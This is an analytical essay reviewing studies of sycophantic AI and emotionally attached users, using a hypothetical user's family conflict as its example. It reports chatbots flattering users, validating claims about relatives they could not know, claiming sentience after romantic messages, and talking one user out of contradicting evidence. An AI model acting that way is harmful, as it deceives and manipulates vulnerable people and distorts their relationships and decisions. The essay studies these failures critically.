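Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a result that few experts expected. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked the decision over with an AI or decided without one.

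The AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and it flattered people in all 30 tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen.

The most likely explanation is that the AI also told people useful things they hadn't thought of. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to it made people slightly more accurate. Sycophancy still did some harm, because an even more sycophantic version moderated people's choices less. But people who used that version weren't significantly more polarised than people who had no AI.

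*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also found little effect on opinions. In the study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one that put accuracy first to one that agreed with almost anything. How often people changed their opinions didn't differ significantly across the versions, though people who talked with the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked with the ordinary model. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

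These results don't contradict the findings on interpersonal conflict, because the AI in these experiments had more to offer. Someone deciding how to invest can benefit from an argument they had overlooked, even if the AI flatters them while making it. Ruth's assistant has only her account to work from. It could still point out that her brother may have his own reasons, but a sycophantic AI is less likely to do that, and if it only agrees with her, it adds almost nothing to what she already believed.

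Conlon and Schwardmann also report that people who used AI tools at least weekly were moderated more than others, but they didn't ask whether people were attached to an AI. The result is mildly reassuring about heavy use, though a weekly user may be someone who just writes reports with an AI.

### Trust doesn't always bring influence

The explanation that attachment leads users to overestimate an AI's honesty assumes that attached users trust the AI more and that this extra trust makes its agreement more persuasive. Several experiments cast doubt on the second assumption.

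In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that the replies came from a person and half that they came from an AI. An AI had written all of them. People trusted the supposed human more, by about half a point for competence and a full point for integrity, but the sycophantic replies influenced both groups equally. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured the same kinds of outcome and similarly found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it affected them.

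A friendly tone did not significantly change people's judgements either. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a warm, humanlike style with a neutral, machinelike one. Neither the style nor its combination with sycophancy significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) likewise found no overall effect of warmth on persuasion. But warmth without a shared history is a poor proxy for attachment, so these results are weak evidence about attached users.

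In the experiment that varied the source, however, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. The calculation at the start would predict this, since an objective adviser wouldn't agree with someone in the wrong. But the experiment didn't randomly assign people to see the adviser as objective, and some may have called it objective because its reply had convinced them. Many participants described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest" when the models were only echoing them.

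In the same experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked how close the adviser and the user seemed to be, which is the nearest any of the three experiments came to measuring a bond. They name objectivity as a notable moderator but report no such result for closeness. Participants had read only one reply, written to someone in an imagined situation, so they can't have felt very close to its author, and we can learn little from the result about people who do.

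#### When agreement arouses suspicion

Flattery can also backfire. In Sun and Wang (2026), *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, 224 people talked with a chatbot about driverless cars for about six minutes. The chatbot either came to agree with them or kept presenting both sides, and it either complimented them or spoke neutrally.

People rated the chatbot that complimented them as less authentic when it adopted their opinion (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than when it kept giving both sides (4.03). But they rated the neutral chatbot as more authentic when it adopted their opinion (4.09) than when it didn't (3.71). Higher authenticity ratings predicted more trust, so agreement lowered trust when it came with compliments and raised it when the tone was neutral. One participant compared the flattering version to a "yes man". Another, who had talked to the neutral version, thought it had agreed with him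 because he was making good points.

The chatbots had no significant overall effect on attitudes to driverless cars. Sun and Wang report that 72.9% of people who talked with a neutral chatbot that agreed with them had their initial view reinforced, compared with 57.1% of those whose neutral chatbot gave both sides. But they counted people whose view hadn't changed as reinforced, so these figures are better evidence that agreement leaves opinions unchanged than that it strengthens them.

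People may become suspicious of validation only past a certain point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies to someone in a conflict, from unsympathetic to extremely sycophantic. Ratings of trust and competence were highest for moderate validation and fell when it became excessive. The fall seemed smaller for some personal conflicts than for conflicts at work. In personal conflicts, warmth ratings rose again for the most sycophantic replies.

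This suggests that attachment could matter for reasons that have little to do with general trust. A stranger who calls Ruth wise and brave for ignoring her brother's calls sounds as if he wants something. The same words may sound natural from a companion who has heard about her mother's illness for months. If a bond stops people from noticing excessive praise, the strongest flattery would put off casual users but work on attached ones. Most experiments on flattery use chatbots that people have just met, so they wouldn't reveal this.

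### Three weeks of affirmation

The longest experiment on sycophancy appears in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 Americans. The team, which includes the three researchers who trained the warm models, mostly compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. This isolates the effect of affirmation better than a comparison with disapproval does.

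In the first study, 228 people said what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted much more emotional support and recognition of their strengths from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two AIs. They rated the sycophantic AI higher on both kinds of support, but no higher on practical advice or new perspectives.

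In the third study, which is relevant to Ruth's aunt, 592 people talked with an AI about a problem and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make this person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), and the researchers measured people's expectations, not whether they went on to have the conversation. But the effects appeared after one exchange with an unfamiliar AI, which suggests that validation can make a second opinion less attractive even before people form a bond with the AI.

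In the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic AI had these effects:

- People became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale.
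- They were less satisfied with their real social contacts (5.51 versus 5.70 out of seven), though they spent about as much time with other people.
- They felt nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The difference was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral AI.
- They reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the neutral AI's.

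People who used the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views than people whose AI had challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral AI. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI also did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked with a neutral AI. This supports the suspicion that part of the effect in the *Science* study came from the disapproving reply. A sycophantic AI may do harm more by failing to make people doubt their views than by making them more certain.

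That would fit Ruth's case quite well. She had already stopped answering her brother's calls before she asked the assistant about it. Its agreement may have added little to her certainty, but a good friend's objection might have reduced it.

In the last study, 500 people had three short exchanges each with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. These people were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that it was the most objective.

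People don't always prefer an AI that agrees with them more. They enjoyed Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-sycophantic AI less than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants rated openly sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model, but they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. People seem to dislike losing the agreement they are used to more than they want extra agreement.

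#### Who was affected most

In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the effects of a sycophantic AI on the main outcomes were not significantly larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice, although many people would expect these groups to be affected most. The researchers had planned these analyses in advance. In the second study, how often people used AI made no significant difference to how supportive they found it.

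These results count against the idea that only vulnerable people are at risk. They also count somewhat against the idea that loneliness, rather than attachment, makes attached users more persuadable. If lonely people don't respond more strongly to validation, loneliness can't explain why attached people would.

But these tests have two weaknesses. First, the main outcomes of the three-week study were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, a flattering view of oneself, and preferring AI to people for advice. The study did not include believing one was right in a quarrel among them. Second, the tests could detect only large differences. If the four groups were about equal in size, the difference in sycophancy's effect between lonelier and less lonely people would have a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The average effect on advice-seeking was only 0.19,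 so the study would probably have missed an effect twice as large in lonely people as in others.

The team didn't test whether attachment to the AI changed the effects. They measured how close people were to the friend or relative they would normally confide in, which is different from attachment to the AI. The AI also forgot everything between conversations. People could still get used to it, and they felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, but it couldn't ask how a hospital visit mentioned in an earlier conversation had gone.

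### What is left for attachment to add

No experiment so far seems to have directly measured whether the same validation sways attached users more than unattached ones. Existing studies either use a chatbot that is new to participants or, like the three-week trial, give participants time to form a bond but don't test whether the bond changes the effect of validation.

Attachment could add to the effect of validation. In the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, people who talked with the sycophantic AI rated themselves at about 5.2 out of seven for being in the right, and most could have rated themselves higher. But some of validation's effect doesn't depend on attachment, since an AI with no history or friendly manner can already shift people's judgement by a point or more compared with one that disapproves.

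Attachment seems most likely to add to this by leading people to hear less from others. That could happen even if attached users are no more gullible, and affirmation alone can make people feel that they have talked enough. The three-week study only partly supports this explanation, since people who used the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as before, though they may have talked with them less about their problems.

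The evidence for inflated trust as an explanation is weaker. People who think an adviser is objective seem to be more easily swayed, but using labels to raise or lower trust has not changed how far people are swayed. Attachment may differ from a label. Ruth's trust rests on months in which the assistant was patient with her and right about her taxes, and a label saying that a human wrote the reply doesn't create that kind of trust. People's ratings of trust may also have little to do with how they weigh what they read.

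Researchers could learn more by extending a trial like the three-week one by a day, measuring each participant's attachment, and then running Lakhan's proposed comparison between a familiar AI and an unfamiliar one. Even if the result were negative, three weeks might be too short for a bond like Ruth's to form.

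## What the conversations of attached users show

Some real conversations on record are with people who have been attached to a chatbot for months, and some of these people write about what they came to believe or do because of it. But in such records, the effects of attachment are hard to separate from those of loneliness or distress.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, nobody read them. A small AI model discarded conversations that clearly involved nothing personal, such as those about debugging code, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one on several scales from "none" to "severe".

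Three of the scales covered ways a conversation could distort someone's picture of *reality*, *value judgements* or *actions*. Claude could distort Ruth's picture of reality by telling her that her brother had never cared about their mother. It could distort her value judgements if she asked it whether she was a bad sister and took its answer as final, and her actions if it wrote a message to her brother that she sent without thinking.

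The researchers distinguished the *potential* for distortion from *actualised* distortion. They compared potential to the position of a doctor, who can shape what patients believe about their health whether or not the doctor ever misleads them. A conversation has severe potential if Claude confirms a paranoid theory, even if the user ends up doubting it. The researchers counted a distorted belief as actualised only if the user's messages contained explicit evidence, such as a statement that they had acted on a false belief or that the conversation had convinced them of one. They accepted "I'm convinced now" as evidence but not "That makes sense". A distorted action counted only if the user also regretted it or felt that it went against their own judgement.

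| Rating | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Actualised distortion of reality | 0.048% | 720 |
| Actualised distortion of actions | 0.018% | 270 |
| Actualised distortion of value judgements | None found | 0 |

The researchers looked for actualised distortion in conversations with either moderate or severe potential to distort reality, so the second row is not a subset of the first. Their more detailed analysis of 7,200 such conversations suggests that the user clearly accepted something false in roughly one in ten. They think they missed many cases, because people who act on bad advice often don't come back to tell the AI.

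Claude most often risked distorting someone's view of reality through sycophantic validation, and rarely by making things up outright. Most frequently, it validated claims about what another person thought or felt, which it had no way of knowing. Users usually invited this by asking for confirmation and then building on the answer, and in most of these conversations the claims grew more extreme.

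One group of conversations is much like Ruth's. Claude called users' relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users they had done the right thing. Some users then relied on what it said when deciding whether to cut off contact. This description comes from an AI-written summary, and the researchers found that such summaries didn't always match the conversations. But the ratings also suggest that personal subjects are riskier. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

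#### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 80% of ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion and for those in which the user had accepted a false belief. It was much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

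Users who had accepted a false belief may have been pleased because they didn't know it was false. Their approval is therefore a poor guide for training, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The researchers also tested a model of the kind used to score replies during training, which Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into giving distorting replies. Choosing the replies this model scored highest didn't make distorting replies much more or less common.

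### Attachment and acceptance

Claude also rated how attached each user seemed. The phrases in the table come from the researchers' instructions.

| Attachment | What the user does | Example phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uses Claude for tasks and may thank it | "Thanks for walking me through this" |
| Mild | Enjoys the chats and may think of it as a friend | "You're really easy to talk to" |
| Moderate | Prefers it to people for emotional support, or values its approval more | "you understand me better than anyone" |
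| Severe | Depends on it for a sense of self | "I don't know who I am without you" |

Moderate or severe attachment appeared in about 4,150 conversations, or one in 360. Ruth would probably count as moderately attached, but only if she put her feelings into words.

Conversations tended to have more potential for distortion when the user was more attached, although this pattern was clearer for dependence and for vulnerability, such as a crisis or severe isolation. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, the share with actualised distortion rose with each level of attachment. Actualised distortion was more strongly associated with attachment and *authority projection* (treating the AI as a superior whose judgement outranks one's own) than with dependence or vulnerability.

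This is the closest real-world evidence comes to answering the question about Ruth, because it shows who gave in among people whose AI had already put them at risk. It would be strong evidence if attached and unattached users had received the same validation, but they probably didn't. The comparison groups moderate and severe potential together, and attached users may have had more of the severe kind. Many of the conversations with strongly attached users also ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so the AI could have agreed with them many times.

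### Distress as a common cause

Distress could produce the same pattern even if attachment had no effect. Suppose that 20% of distressed users accept a false belief when an AI validates it, compared with 5% of other users, and that attachment makes no difference in either group. Suppose also that 80% of attached users are distressed, but only 20% of unattached users are. Then the share who accept the belief would be:

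- attached users: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%
- unattached users: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%

If distress made users more likely both to become attached and to accept a harmful belief, attached users could look twice as easy to persuade even if attachment itself had no effect. Comparing attached and unattached users who were equally distressed would reveal the mistake, because both groups would accept the belief equally often. Sharma and colleagues report the raw rates at each level of attachment, without adjusting for vulnerability.

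However, Sharma and colleagues found that attachment had a stronger association with actualised distortion than vulnerability did, which suggests that distress doesn't explain the pattern. If it did, vulnerability should have had the stronger association. In the invented example, where attachment matters only as a sign of distress, distressed users are four times as likely as others to accept the belief, while attached users are only about twice as likely.

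This is evidence that distress isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't decisive. Claude could rate vulnerability only from what users mentioned, and the scale covered problems ranging from money trouble to health anxiety. If loneliness matters most, such a broad and noisy measure might miss much of its effect, and the attachment measure might capture it instead. However, the three-week trial of sycophantic AI found no significantly larger effects in people with weaker social ties.

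#### Who turns to companions

There is better evidence that isolated people are more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the app and were more willing to confide in chatbots.

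People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The gap was wider among those who used it intensively and those who confided in it a lot. Intensive use in general, however, was associated with higher well-being, so it is hard to tell who is struggling from the amount of use alone.

If a chatbot companion made up for a lack of friends, companionship should have looked more beneficial, or at least less harmful, for people with few friends. Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful difference. But their measure of well-being included loneliness and social support, so lonely people would score lower on it whatever their chatbot did for them.

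The researchers used three measures of companionship: people's main reason for using the app, their descriptions of their favourite chatbot, and 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of them donated. All three were associated with lower well-being. The finding about confiding is less certain because it appeared only with the first measure.

This appears to be the source of the earlier contrast between the 92.9% of people who showed companionship-style behaviour and the 11.8% who said they used AI for companionship. The contrast is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. The 92.9% is the share of chat donors who had at least one companionship-style conversation, while the 11.8% is the share of everyone surveyed who chose companionship as their *main* reason. Someone could use Character.AI mostly for entertainment, have one heartfelt conversation, and answer the survey accurately.

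The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that companions may cause the harm. But Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once and acknowledge that people with low well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT had a similar problem in 2025 when they linked heavy use to emotional dependence in the four-week trial described earlier.

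Studies that follow people over time give better evidence of whether isolation or attachment came first. PsyPost reports that in the 12-month loneliness study mentioned earlier, people who felt less socially connected used social chatbots more four months later. More chatbot use did not lead to lower social connection, though it may have increased loneliness. This makes it more plausible that isolation comes before attachment, as it would have to if it caused both attachment and credulity.

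Attached users might also accept more harmful validation because they see fewer people who would disagree. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) provides some evidence on this from a study that surveyed people twice. At the second survey, those who confided more in chatbots spent somewhat less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.15). Less time with others was associated with lower well-being, but the indirect link between confiding and well-being was tiny (−0.02). By comparison, earlier well-being predicted later well-being with a coefficient of 0.74. The second survey measured both confiding and time with others, so people may also have confided in a chatbot because they had less company.

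### When trust counts as attachment

The way attachment was rated could also explain part of its association with accepting false beliefs. One of the researchers' examples of moderate attachment is a user who needs to hear from the AI that they will be okay and adds, "when you say it, I actually believe it". A user who says this is rated as attached partly because they believe what the AI tells them.

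Authority projection has the same problem more severely, since "you know better than me" is close to a statement of acceptance. The two factors with the strongest associations are therefore also the two defined most by trust in the AI. This weakens the clue that distress isn't the explanation, because attachment may have had a stronger association than vulnerability only because its definition includes part of the outcome.

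A second overlap involves beliefs about the AI. Severe attachment includes treating Claude as a partner with a lasting identity, and the false beliefs that users accepted included claims that AI is conscious. A user who says that Claude is her husband and has become conscious could count as both severely attached and misled about reality. Her case would strengthen the association between the two without showing that she would believe Claude on other subjects, such as her brother.

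The same model also rated both attachment and acceptance from the same conversation. An "I love you" might make it more likely to count a vague "you're right" as conviction. The researchers compared its ratings of potential, attachment and the other risk factors with a person's on 50 conversations. They matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time, and attachment was among the scales with the most exact matches. But the researchers could check the ratings of actualised distortion on only a handful of positive examples, because such cases were rare.

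#### People who tell the AI more

Attached users may also be more likely to report what they did. Suppose Ruth and an accountant both accept Claude's view that their brothers are selfish and stop answering their brothers' calls. The next evening, Ruth tells Claude that it opened her eyes, but the accountant never mentions it. Only Ruth's case would count as actualised, though Claude influenced both equally.

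Attached users have more conversations in which to report back and more reason to do so. The AI-written summary of users who accepted false beliefs gives "thank you for saving the day Claude" as a sign of belief, but an affectionate user might write that after getting help with a spreadsheet.

Openness and distress often seem to go together in Zhang and colleagues' chat logs. Of the conversations in which people revealed the most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Distressed users may therefore be both more vulnerable to bad advice and more likely to reveal that they followed it.

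For actions, the bias could go the other way. An action counted only if the user connected it to the AI's influence and either regretted it or recognised that it went against their own judgement. Users who are fond of the AI may instead blame themselves, or decide that the advice was good and someone else ruined the outcome. The ratings would then miss some attached users who had been misled.

Researchers could fix some of these problems by reanalysing the same conversations. They could use one model to assess attachment from only what the user wrote before the AI validated the belief, and another to assess acceptance from only what came afterwards, with terms of affection removed. They could also leave out beliefs about the AI and compare only conversations of similar length. To deal with differences in openness, they would have to ask attached and unattached users the same questions later,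 including those who never came back to say what had happened.

Until someone does this, the study gives a modest reason to think that attached users accept more harmful validation. It can't show how much more, or how much of the difference attachment causes.

### Nineteen people who were harmed

Months of chat logs can show how affection and validation develop together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people whose use of chatbots had, by their own account or their family's, harmed them psychologically. The researchers found participants through a survey and a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. One participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

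The team developed 28 labels for messages and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of 560 sampled decisions.

The paper gives the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Either figure is very high, but the category is broad. It includes summarising what the user has just said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which a good therapist also does. More worryingly, the chatbots told users in 37.5% of messages that they or their ideas had grand significance. One participant thought they had found a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein.

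All 19 participants expressed friendship or romantic interest toward a chatbot. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it too within its next few messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

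Affection could therefore expose users to more validation by prolonging conversations. But people may also declare affection because they are already absorbed in a long conversation, and Moore and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. In the few messages after a romantic one, users were 0.4 times as likely as usual to express a delusion, perhaps because they were talking about love instead of physics.

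Individual cases suggest other ways a bond might matter. One participant showed the chatbot articles and comments from people they knew that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger for having discovered something hidden. Ruth's assistant could likewise make her aunt's objections less convincing to her, even if Ruth still hears them.

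Another participant began to suspect that the chatbot had lied, but decided that it hadn't known it was lying and that "a better and true friend" wouldn't walk away after one fight. Affection seems to have kept this participant with a chatbot they had reason to distrust. This is only one case, though, and the participant had at least begun to doubt what the chatbot said.

#### What is missing without a comparison group

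Moore and colleagues included only people whose logs showed signs of delusion, and all of them had also expressed a bond with a chatbot. Because nobody in the sample had one without the other, the study can't show whether attached people are at greater risk. It also can't show whether sycophancy raises the risk, because people who came to no harm may have received just as much of it.

Finding a bond in all 19 people is also not very surprising, because one friendly message was enough to count and some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Bonds are also common among people who weren't selected for harm. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, 51% described their relationship with their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Character.AI encourages such relationships more than ChatGPT does, so the two groups aren't directly comparable, but many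 people feel this way without joining a support group.

The sample probably also leaves out people who still believe what their chatbot told them, because participants had to recognise that the chatbot had done harm. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had accepted false beliefs continued to hold them. If strong attachment makes such beliefs harder to give up, the most attached people may be the least likely to volunteer.

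A better study would match each participant with someone who had sent a similar number of messages to the same chatbot over a similar period without coming to harm. Researchers could then compare how much affection the two expressed before the first delusional message. Later affection could be a result of the delusion, because a person who comes to believe that a chatbot is conscious has a new reason to love it.

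## How attached users take correction, and how an AI can give it

Suppose Ruth's assistant stops agreeing with her and tells her she may have misjudged her brother. Her attachment could make this harder to take, because she had counted on the assistant to be on her side and may feel betrayed. But her attachment could also make it easier to admit a mistake, because she has less to lose if she feels sure the assistant will be just as kind to her tomorrow, whatever she did in March.

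If correction from an AI feels like betrayal to attached users, developers should try to keep bonds weak. If the bond instead makes users feel safe enough to listen, developers could use it as therapists do. The best evidence that closeness helps people listen comes from research on human relationships.

### Closeness and bad news between people

Kumashiro and Sedikides (2005), in *Taking on Board Liability-Focused Information*, tested whether thinking about a close relationship makes people more willing to learn about their weaknesses. In the first experiment, 110 American students took a hard test that they believed measured intelligence, then spent about 15 minutes writing about a relationship that was close and positive, close and negative, or neutral. The researchers told everyone that they had done poorly and asked how much they wanted to read about their weak points. The second experiment,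 with 95 students, used a different test and added distant relationships to separate the effect of closeness from that of pleasantness.

| Relationship students wrote about | Interest in their weaknesses, experiment 1 (1–9) | Experiment 2 (0–8) |
|---|---|---|
| Close and positive | 5.05 | 4.15 |
| Close and negative | 4.01 | 3.25 |
| Neutral | 4.21 | Not tested |
| Distant and positive | Not tested | 3.02 |
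| Distant and negative | Not tested | 2.91 |

In both experiments, students who had written about a close, positive relationship were more interested in the information than the others were, by about half a standard deviation (correlations of 0.24 and 0.23), though they still expected it to be unpleasant. Thinking about a pleasant acquaintance didn't have the same effect. The second experiment ruled out better mood and higher self-esteem as explanations, and warm feelings toward the other person seemed to explain part of the effect.

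But the students got the bad news from a test and only thought about the close person. If the result carries over to AI, thinking about her assistant might make Ruth more willing to hear what her aunt thinks, but that doesn't mean she would accept criticism from the assistant itself. The experiments also measured interest in criticism, and people can read it with interest and then reject it.

Feeling understood may also make people less sure of themselves. In Science Trends' *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility*, the psychologist Harry Reis describes three experiments and a diary study that he and his colleagues published in 2018. Some participants recalled a time when someone close to them had been understanding and appreciative, and others recalled a time when someone close to them had not been. In another version, people listed either two or ten kind things their partner had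 done that week. Most people struggle to think of ten, which can make them doubt how much their partner values them.

The researchers then measured how much people overrated themselves. Students compared themselves with the average student on 23 traits, adults estimated their share of 26 household chores, and a third group saw the answers to 13 trivia questions and said what they would have guessed. People who felt more appreciated overrated themselves less on all three measures. In the diary study, students felt more open to opposing views on days they felt better understood, though a good day could have caused both. Reis gives the direction of these results but not their size.

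Feeling understood differs from being flattered. In the political experiments described earlier, people thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, whereas Reis's participants became more modest when they felt appreciated. A bond based on feeling understood might therefore make Ruth more open to correction, while one based on constant agreement might not.

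The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that some early attempts to teach intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, made people more defensive by pointing out their limitations. More recent work suggests that showing people their mistakes can help if they also get a chance to affirm that it is okay to be wrong. Thinking about a responsive partner may similarly make being wrong feel less threatening.

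Two further studies look at the actual person someone is talking to, which is closer to Ruth's situation. *A Tri-Factor Model of Relationship-Specific Intellectual Humility* (Davis, Lemay and colleagues, 2025) studied 498 people and found that the same person can be readier to admit error in one relationship than in another. Respect, care and a sense of safety were each associated with greater readiness. Constructive Dialogue Institute's *Building a Culture of Constructive Dialogue on Campus* describes a study by Katherine Thorson and colleagues in which 937 people had four weekly guided conversations with someone new. Those who felt friendlier toward their partner became more intellectually humble. Neither study randomly assigned people to feel close, and people may warm to partners who are easy to agree with.

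It is uncertain whether an AI can offer the same safety as a friend, because the evidence that people use AI as a secure base is tentative. People who worry about rejection tend to be more emotionally attached to AI, and they may take criticism harder than the average student.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that a chatbot's words can hurt more when the user is attached. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts about Character.AI, describes a user whose self-esteem suffered from talking to a chatbot, and attributes this to emotional attachment. But words often hurt because people take them seriously, so Ruth might be more upset than a casual user by the same correction and also more likely to think about it afterwards.

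### When a company changes the companion

The best-documented protests by attached users followed changes that companies made to the AI. Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. According to De Freitas's research, cited by Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13% in the 30 days before the update to 38% in the 30 days after it on the Replika forum, and from 20% to 33% over the same period on the ChatGPT forum.

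Some Replika users took the end of role-play as a romantic rejection. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These terms are not diagnoses, and people who post on such forums are probably heavier users than most.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied 30 such changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Reddit posts immediately showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression. The reaction tended to be worse when a change removed features people used to keep up the relationship. Unless a change cut off access completely, the researchers included it only if users had already reacted badly, so their averages overstate how people respond to a typical update.

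#### What the protesters were angry about

These reactions don't show that attached users refuse correction. Suppose Ruth had opened ChatGPT in August 2025 and a colder model had told her to ring her brother. If she had posted an angry message that night, it might have been about losing a friend, having no say in the change, the model's tone or its advice. Only anger about the advice would be a refusal of correction.

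People can protest loudly even when nobody has corrected them. Replika's update removed intimacy and did not challenge anything users believed, yet negative posts rose by 25 points, compared with 13 on the ChatGPT forum. This comparison doesn't rule out that less agreeable replies added to the ChatGPT protest, because the two products attract different users and OpenAI had advertised its update in advance.

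*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #keep4o messages from ChatGPT users, posted on X by 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to discuss users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

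Complaints about losing a choice therefore seem partly separate from complaints about losing a friend, though people who complain about lost choice would naturally talk about rights. A few posts do sound angry about pushback. One user accused GPT-5 of ignoring people's emotions and "even daring to make demands".

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts up to the end of March. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 36.7% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 30.6% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, 29.3% appealed to users' rights, and 28.2% argued that nothing else was as good. These figures overlap because a post could give two reasons. Wu had no separate category for users who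 objected to being contradicted, so the study can't show how common that objection was.

#### Corrections from a different model

ChatGPT switched some users to a different model in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that this could happen when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. About 8% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about this switching and other changes in the model's behavior.

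If closeness makes correction easier to accept, switching models loses that advantage. Ruth would be upset, and something that felt like a stranger would be telling her she might be wrong. But if correction damages the bond, switching might protect her relationship with the assistant, because she could blame the other model for the correction.

A correction is also easy to dismiss when the user can blame someone else for it. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied five Reddit communities and found that people separate their companion from the technology that runs it. A forum summary of the paper, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, explains that users can believe their companion still exists but the company has trapped or censored it. The research was about losing companions, but the same belief could lead a user to dismiss a correction.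 If Ruth takes the assistant's agreement as its real opinion and blames the company whenever the assistant disagrees, nothing the assistant tells her can change her mind about her brother.

A user may also be able to edit the companion. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports interviews with people whose AI companions can act on their own. Some users responded to failures by modifying the system, restricting what it could do or using it less. One participant said that technical faults affected her mood a little but not the relationship, which suggests a bond can survive some frustration. But unlike with her aunt, Ruth could rewrite her assistant's instructions until it stopped objecting.

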